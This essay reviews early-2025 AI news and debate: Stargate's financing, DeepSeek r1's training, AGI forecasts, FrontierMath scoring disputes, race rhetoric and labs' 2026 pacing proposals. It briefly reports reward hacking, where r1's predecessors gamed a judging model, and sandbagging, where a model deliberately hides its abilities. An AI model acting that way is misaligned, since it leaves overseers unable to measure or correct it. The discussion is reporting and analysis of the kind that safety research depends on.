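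Mowshowitz points out that Stargate "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years, which is different from having the money or being bound to spend it. OpenAI also said it would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. That does not mean the partners had already raised it, and OpenAI did not say how much they had spent. The only commitments Mowshowitz mentions come from a post on X, which claimed that SoftBank and OpenAI would each put in $15 billion, together 6 percent of the $500 billion, and seek the rest from investors and lenders.

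Mowshowitz compares Stargate's $500 billion total with Microsoft's plan to spend $80 billion on data centres that year. At that rate Microsoft would spend $400 billion in five years, and he expected the real figure to exceed $500 billion. The comparison is slightly generous to Microsoft, since Stargate's total covers four years, in which Microsoft would spend $320 billion at the same rate. Microsoft was also building for all its customers, while Stargate was building for only one. Mowshowitz's main point still holds, though, because the industry was already investing on this scale and forecasts of the computing power that future models would need had implied similar sums.

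He found the figure stranger given that investors had recently valued OpenAI at about $170 billion, which meant building $500 billion of data centres for a customer worth a third as much. His explanation was that outside investors had bought only a limited share of OpenAI's future profits, and the non-profit that controlled the company held most of the potential gain.

Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company and was advising Trump, responded to the announcement by saying that the partners "don't actually have the money". He said he had it on good authority that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Sam Altman said this was wrong and invited him to visit the first site. When a television interviewer asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about the dispute, he said only that he was good for his $80 billion.

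Musk had an obvious interest in embarrassing a competitor, but Altman's answer did not deal with the charge, because construction at one site in Texas shows only that the partners could pay for that site. An unnamed insider, quoted in the same post on X, said they had not worked out the structure or the financing and had no money committed. Mowshowitz's reading seems the fairest, given what was known that week. He thought the companies could raise the sum between them, especially with Microsoft and Nvidia involved. But he doubted that SoftBank, which was supposed to provide the money, already had it, and he suspected that the announcement was partly meant to attract investors.

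### Trump's part in it

Trump called Stargate a "resounding declaration of confidence in America's potential under a new president" and said it would create 100,000 jobs almost immediately. The government was not paying for any of it, and OpenAI's own announcement said that construction was under way in Texas. Altman told Trump at the White House that they could not have done it without him. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, called this a brazen lie, because construction had started long before.

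Mowshowitz shared Hashim's low opinion of Altman's honesty but thought Trump had made a substantial difference. In *Stargate AI-1* he argues that building AI infrastructure in America takes demand, money and permission. OpenAI had the demand and could probably find the money, so the obstacle was permission. Trump's energy orders suggested that the partners could expect help with power plants and transmission lines, and fewer extra conditions. At the announcement, Altman complained about how hard it had become to build power plants and data centres in the United States.

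The Texas site weakens this argument because the builders had already started work there under Biden. Biden had also just ordered agencies to speed up very large data centres, so his party was hardly opposed to them. Permission better explains the later sites, which would need far more electricity than the first.

Mowshowitz also credits Trump with raising the sum. Son said he had promised to invest $100 billion after the election, Trump had told him to make it $200 billion, and he had now come back with $500 billion. Mowshowitz believes this and admires how Trump handled a man who likes to think big, though he admits that Son had good reason to flatter the president. If the story is true, it also somewhat supports the doubts about financing, because a figure that grows fivefold in a few weeks is unlikely to be based on a detailed budget.

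In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more sites, in Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and the Midwest. OpenAI put Stargate's planned capacity at nearly 7 gigawatts, including the first site at Abilene, Texas, and its planned investment at more than $400 billion over three years. It was already running models at Abilene, within nine months of the January announcement. By then OpenAI also described the $500 billion as a commitment, a stronger word than it had used in January. Most of this capacity and investment was still only planned, however. The original four-year timeline ends in January 2029.

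## Claims that AGI was near and the argument over racing to build it

OpenAI described Stargate as a critical step towards AGI. Many people in the industry were saying that week that AGI was only a few years away, and the best new evidence for their view was r1. Mowshowitz covered their claims in a section of #100 called "Whistling in the Dark".

### How r1 learned to reason

DeepSeek taught r1 to reason mostly by trial and error. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that it started from the base version of V3 and gave it questions whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics problems and coding exercises. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. The program rewarded an attempt for reaching the right answer and for following the required layout, but it ignored the quality of the reasoning in between. The training method then compared each attempt with the rest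 of its group:

advantage = (reward for the attempt − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the right ones. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

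DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, in this way alone. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its reasoning also grew longer, and it began to check its own work without having been given examples. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make r1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, along with training in general writing and helpfulness.

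In *On DeepSeek's r1*, Mowshowitz rated r1 slightly below o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) also judged it almost as good. But r1 cost roughly $2.19 per million output tokens, against $60 for o1, and it showed its reasoning, while OpenAI hid o1's. Mowshowitz often found the reasoning more useful than the answer, because he could see what the model had missed and improve his question.

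Reading it also made him slightly doubtful about how far the method would go. He thought r1 reasoned like an ordinary person who knew a great deal and worked quickly. On one game theory puzzle, it kept guessing, noticing it was wrong and repeating the same mistakes. He took this as tentative evidence that more computing power alone would not improve the method much further. *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), from ARC Prize, a foundation that promotes research towards AGI, likewise argued that AGI still needed new ideas.

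DeepSeek's app soon reached first place in Apple's iPhone store, as Mowshowitz reported in *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*. The company was still close to its American rivals in 2026, when the programmer Simon Willison described its V4 preview models as almost at the frontier for a fraction of the price.

### Forecasts of AGI

Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be better than people at almost everything, including robotics, in two to three years, or between January 2027 and January 2028. He also told CNBC that he had never been so confident that very powerful systems were close. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but Andrew Curran, whose post about the interview Mowshowitz quotes, thought people should take Amodei seriously.

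Peter Wildeford, who had finished in the top 20 of a well-known annual forecasting contest three years in a row, expected a slower change. His median date for all remote jobs being automated was the end of 2033. He thought some other jobs would survive because customers prefer people, and that good robots might be hard to build. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought mass unemployment was unlikely because he could imagine everyone being dead in ten years, but could hardly imagine a world where AI left people alive and out of work.

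After days of rumours about a breakthrough at OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that the company had not built AGI and would not release it the following month, and he asked people to cut their expectations a hundredfold. Mowshowitz adjusted his only a little. Altman's denial covered the next month, so it did not contradict Amodei's forecast. It fits less well with Altman's appearance at the White House that week to announce $500 billion of data centres.

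None of these forecasts has reached its date. Opinion about them remains very divided:

- The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That would put Amodei roughly on schedule.
- The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AI that outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a milestone close to Wildeford's. Their median date was 2050, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

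Short-term forecasts give some evidence of how well people who expect AGI soon understand the technology. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 were close on most technical tests. But they expected the leading AI companies' annualised revenue to reach $16 billion, when it reached $30.4 billion, and they expected far more public concern about technology than pollsters found. Wildeford came 14th. However, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner, so a good record over one year is little evidence of who is right about AGI.

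### FrontierMath as a test

In #100, Mowshowitz discussed a forecast by Sentinel, a forecasting group. It gave even odds that OpenAI would score at least 50 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, a one in six chance of at least 75 percent, and a 4 percent chance of at least 90 percent. Mowshowitz thought these odds were too low, though not crazy. He noted that the problems came in several levels of difficulty, so a model could master the easiest level and still score below 50 percent.

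The best score had been 2 percent until 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had scored about 25 percent. Epoch AI first disclosed OpenAI's support that day, because its contract had forbidden it to do so earlier. Some people doubted the score when they later learned that OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. One critic, Mikhail Samin, offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse to put that agreement in writing.

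Ozzie Gooen, another critic, pointed out that developers could improve a model's performance on this particular test without training on the problems, by testing successive versions on them and keeping whatever worked. Even a written promise not to train on them would not have prevented this. Gary Marcus went further and called the o3 demonstration rigged. He first said that competitors could not try the test, then corrected himself, saying they could take it but could not see the full set of problems and solutions as OpenAI could.

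Later results give some reason to trust OpenAI's scores. In 2025 Epoch added a harder set of problems, Tier 4, to FrontierMath. It gave OpenAI 28 of them and withheld 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18 percent of the problems OpenAI had and 50 percent of those OpenAI had never seen. If OpenAI had cheated, the model would have done better on the problems OpenAI had. These results do not establish that o3's scores were sound, because o3 was a different model that OpenAI had tested on different problems a year earlier.

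The best score on the original problems, now called Tiers 1 to 3, was 40.7 percent at the end of 2025. OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports 40.3 percent for the company's best model. OpenAI missed the 50 percent mark, so Mowshowitz's criticism of the forecasters looks wrong, although a single result cannot show that even odds were right. Others also expected a higher score. The median of 15 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was at one point almost 66 percent (*What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, 2024).

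But the test had serious faults. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that Epoch corrected 123 of the 300 original problems in June 2026 and removed another five. A model can lose marks for a correct solution if the official answer is wrong. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* now lists a mathematics score of 67 percent for that model, apparently on the corrected problems. If so, AI could already solve well over half of them in December 2025, and Mowshowitz had judged the pace of progress more accurately than the official score suggests.

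Progress was even faster in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87 percent on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. It scored 88 percent on the separate Tier 4, compared with 14.6 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking at its release.

### The language of a race

On 21 January 2025, Scale AI ran an advertisement in the Washington Post with the slogan "New Administration, same goal: Win on AI". Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, said the new administration had the strength to keep America ahead of China. Logan Graham of Anthropic used similar language to recruit staff. He called AGI a national security issue and wanted to push models to their limits to gain an extra one to two years' advantage.

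Neither of them had room for a full argument, but there is a reasonable one. If several countries can build AGI, one country cannot prevent it by stopping and can only affect who builds it first. A developer well ahead of its rivals can pause when a model looks dangerous without losing its lead, while one with a competitor just behind it will be tempted to carry on. Early access to powerful models also gives a country time to find their dangers and prepare defences. Graham said afterwards that this was what he had meant.

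The argument depends on the lead lasting and on the leader being willing to use it for safety. That week's events cast doubt on the first condition. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and four months later DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched the finished o1, along with its weights and an account of its method. OpenAI's real lead was longer, because it had better models in development, but it was hard to keep. On the second condition, OpenAI had promised in 2023 to give a fifth of its computing power to safety research. Fortune reported in 2024 that it had not, as Mowshowitz recalls in *Stargate AI-1*.

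Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, called Wang's framing horrible. He wrote that people are "all in this together" and would probably all die if they turned AI development into a war. Mowshowitz agreed. He thought advocates of a race were mistaken that the primary danger was the wrong person getting AGI first, because a system nobody can control threatens the winner too. He did not see how Graham's clarification helped, and he wrote that this kind of talk made it very difficult to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt.

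Someone who thinks developers will probably keep control of AGI has little reason to accept this objection, and would reasonably worry more about what a hostile government might do with AGI. Shear and Mowshowitz's position also requires other countries to cooperate, or at least not to exploit American restraint. Talk of a race makes that harder to arrange, but dropping it would not be enough to secure an agreement.

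Yet Mowshowitz approved of four of Wang's five proposals, rejecting only use-based regulation. Wang wanted the government to:

- direct its AI spending towards computing power and data
- review existing regulations with a view to wider use of AI
- require federal agencies to be ready for AI by 2027
- build much more energy capacity

Two of these are mainly about using AI, which fits Mowshowitz's enthusiasm for its everyday benefits. More computing power and energy would also help companies train the systems he fears. He could answer that strong rules on the most capable models would make them safe, but Trump had just revoked the reporting requirement that Mowshowitz considered most important.

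*Stargate AI-1* shows the same tension. Mowshowitz praised Trump's handling of the investors but ended close to despair, which he blamed on Stargate's $500 billion, the nationalist rhetoric "from all sides including Anthropic" and the pressure that DeepSeek had put on American companies. Unless something changed, he expected people to build machines more capable than themselves as fast as they could and put them in charge of everything, with almost no margin for error. He thought this would kill everyone by default, even if the technical problems were quite solvable. He still had some hope that solutions existed, and said it was often easiest to play well with one's back against the wall.

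### "Slow down and do what?"

An OpenAI employee who worked on alignment and posts on X as Roon had compared controlling superintelligence to binding a demon. Max Winga asked why someone with that view did not want to slow down and get it right. Roon replied that he had never heard a great answer to "slow down and do what?" Mowshowitz collected three answers in #100.

Rob Bensinger wanted researchers to find ways of improving human cognition that did not risk creating a superintelligence, and he said this would require an international halt. Roon asked how much smarter people would have to be, and whether existing AI was not already the best aid to intelligence they had. Yudkowsky suggested 15 to 30 IQ points above the mathematician John von Neumann. Mowshowitz said that AI helps people do far more with the intelligence they have but mostly does not raise it.

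A serious problem with Bensinger's plan is how long it could take. Nobody knows how to raise adult intelligence by nearly that much, and a method that worked only on embryos or children would take decades to produce researchers. Governments would have to maintain the halt throughout. Smarter people might also use their abilities to build superintelligence sooner, so the plan works only if they are more cautious as well.

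A simpler answer was to wait until someone knows how to build superintelligence safely. Mowshowitz admitted that this leaves Roon's question open, because it does not explain how researchers would find out. Studying today's models might not teach them enough if the worst problems appear only in stronger ones. However, that is an argument about how long a pause should last. Researchers can use the extra time to study existing models, and Roon would have to show that no such work was left before calling a pause useless.

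Others had no plan for the time. They said that if nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, nobody should be allowed to build it, "because otherwise we die". This is the most direct reply to Roon, since it puts the burden on the people who want to build. Someone without a cure for a disease can still object to a treatment that will probably kill the patient. But the reply depends on the prediction of death, which many AI researchers reject. A ban with no agreed way to end it could also delay medical progress by decades.

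Enforcement is a problem for all three answers. Superintelligence may need far more computation than r1, which fell well below Biden's threshold, and that would make attempts to build it easier to detect. But a halt would still need China's agreement and a way to check that every country complied.

### Learning while building

A version of this dispute came up on X, where people debated whether to work out how to control superintelligence before building it or while building it. One person who favored working it out first compared the task to asking Enrico Fermi to design safeguards for a nuclear chain reaction he had never observed, then pointed out that Fermi had done that for the first reactor, in Chicago. This person argued that good theories allow people to plan.

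Mowshowitz thought solving the problem "while building it" made sense only if the builders expected to use the AI itself to solve it. They would then be telling a system smarter than they were, whose aims they did not trust, to correct its own aims by a method they did not understand. A LessWrong reader strongly disagreed, writing that engineers normally begin with a general plan and discover the difficult cases as they work, which requires no help from the thing they are building.

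The reader is right that Mowshowitz's conclusion does not follow, as DeepSeek's own work illustrates. Its researchers found that when they used a second model to judge answers, r1's predecessors could learn to score highly without doing better work. So they used fixed rules for reasoning problems, and in the last stage of r1's training they used the judging model only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. They learned about this problem by training models, and the mistakes had minor consequences.

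Mowshowitz worried about mistakes that people cannot correct afterwards. Yudkowsky similarly argued in #100 that alignment had not yet prevented any large-scale harm, because existing models were too weak to cause it. Experience with weak models may therefore give engineers too much confidence in methods that have never been tested on models capable of such harm. Mowshowitz accepted that developers should learn from each generation of models and use AI to help with the research. He insisted only that they finish before the systems become too capable to control, so he and the reader mostly disagreed about how much work could safely be left until late.

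Developers would also need to decide what to do when a model misbehaves. One example is sandbagging, where a model deliberately hides what it can do. The researcher Joshua Clymer had suggested ways to deal with it, including further training. Mowshowitz wanted developers to stop using the model until they knew how the problem had arisen. He feared that narrow training would remove the visible symptom and leave the cause in place.

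### The labs in November 2026

By late 2026 the companies themselves were discussing limits. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at both companies no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely. On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities.

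Amodei's answer to Roon's question is therefore to slow down and work on security and alignment. This is a notable change from the recruitment language that Mowshowitz had criticised, but its practical effect is small. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments, and its competitors have not stopped.

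OpenAI made a more ambitious proposal the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AI companies agree on how far their models may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The proposal comes close to the demand that nobody build superintelligence without an answer, but the companies would make the agreement among themselves.

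They would first have to agree on a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to work with OpenAI but objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. He also warned that a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the kind of trial-and-error training DeepSeek had used to make r1.
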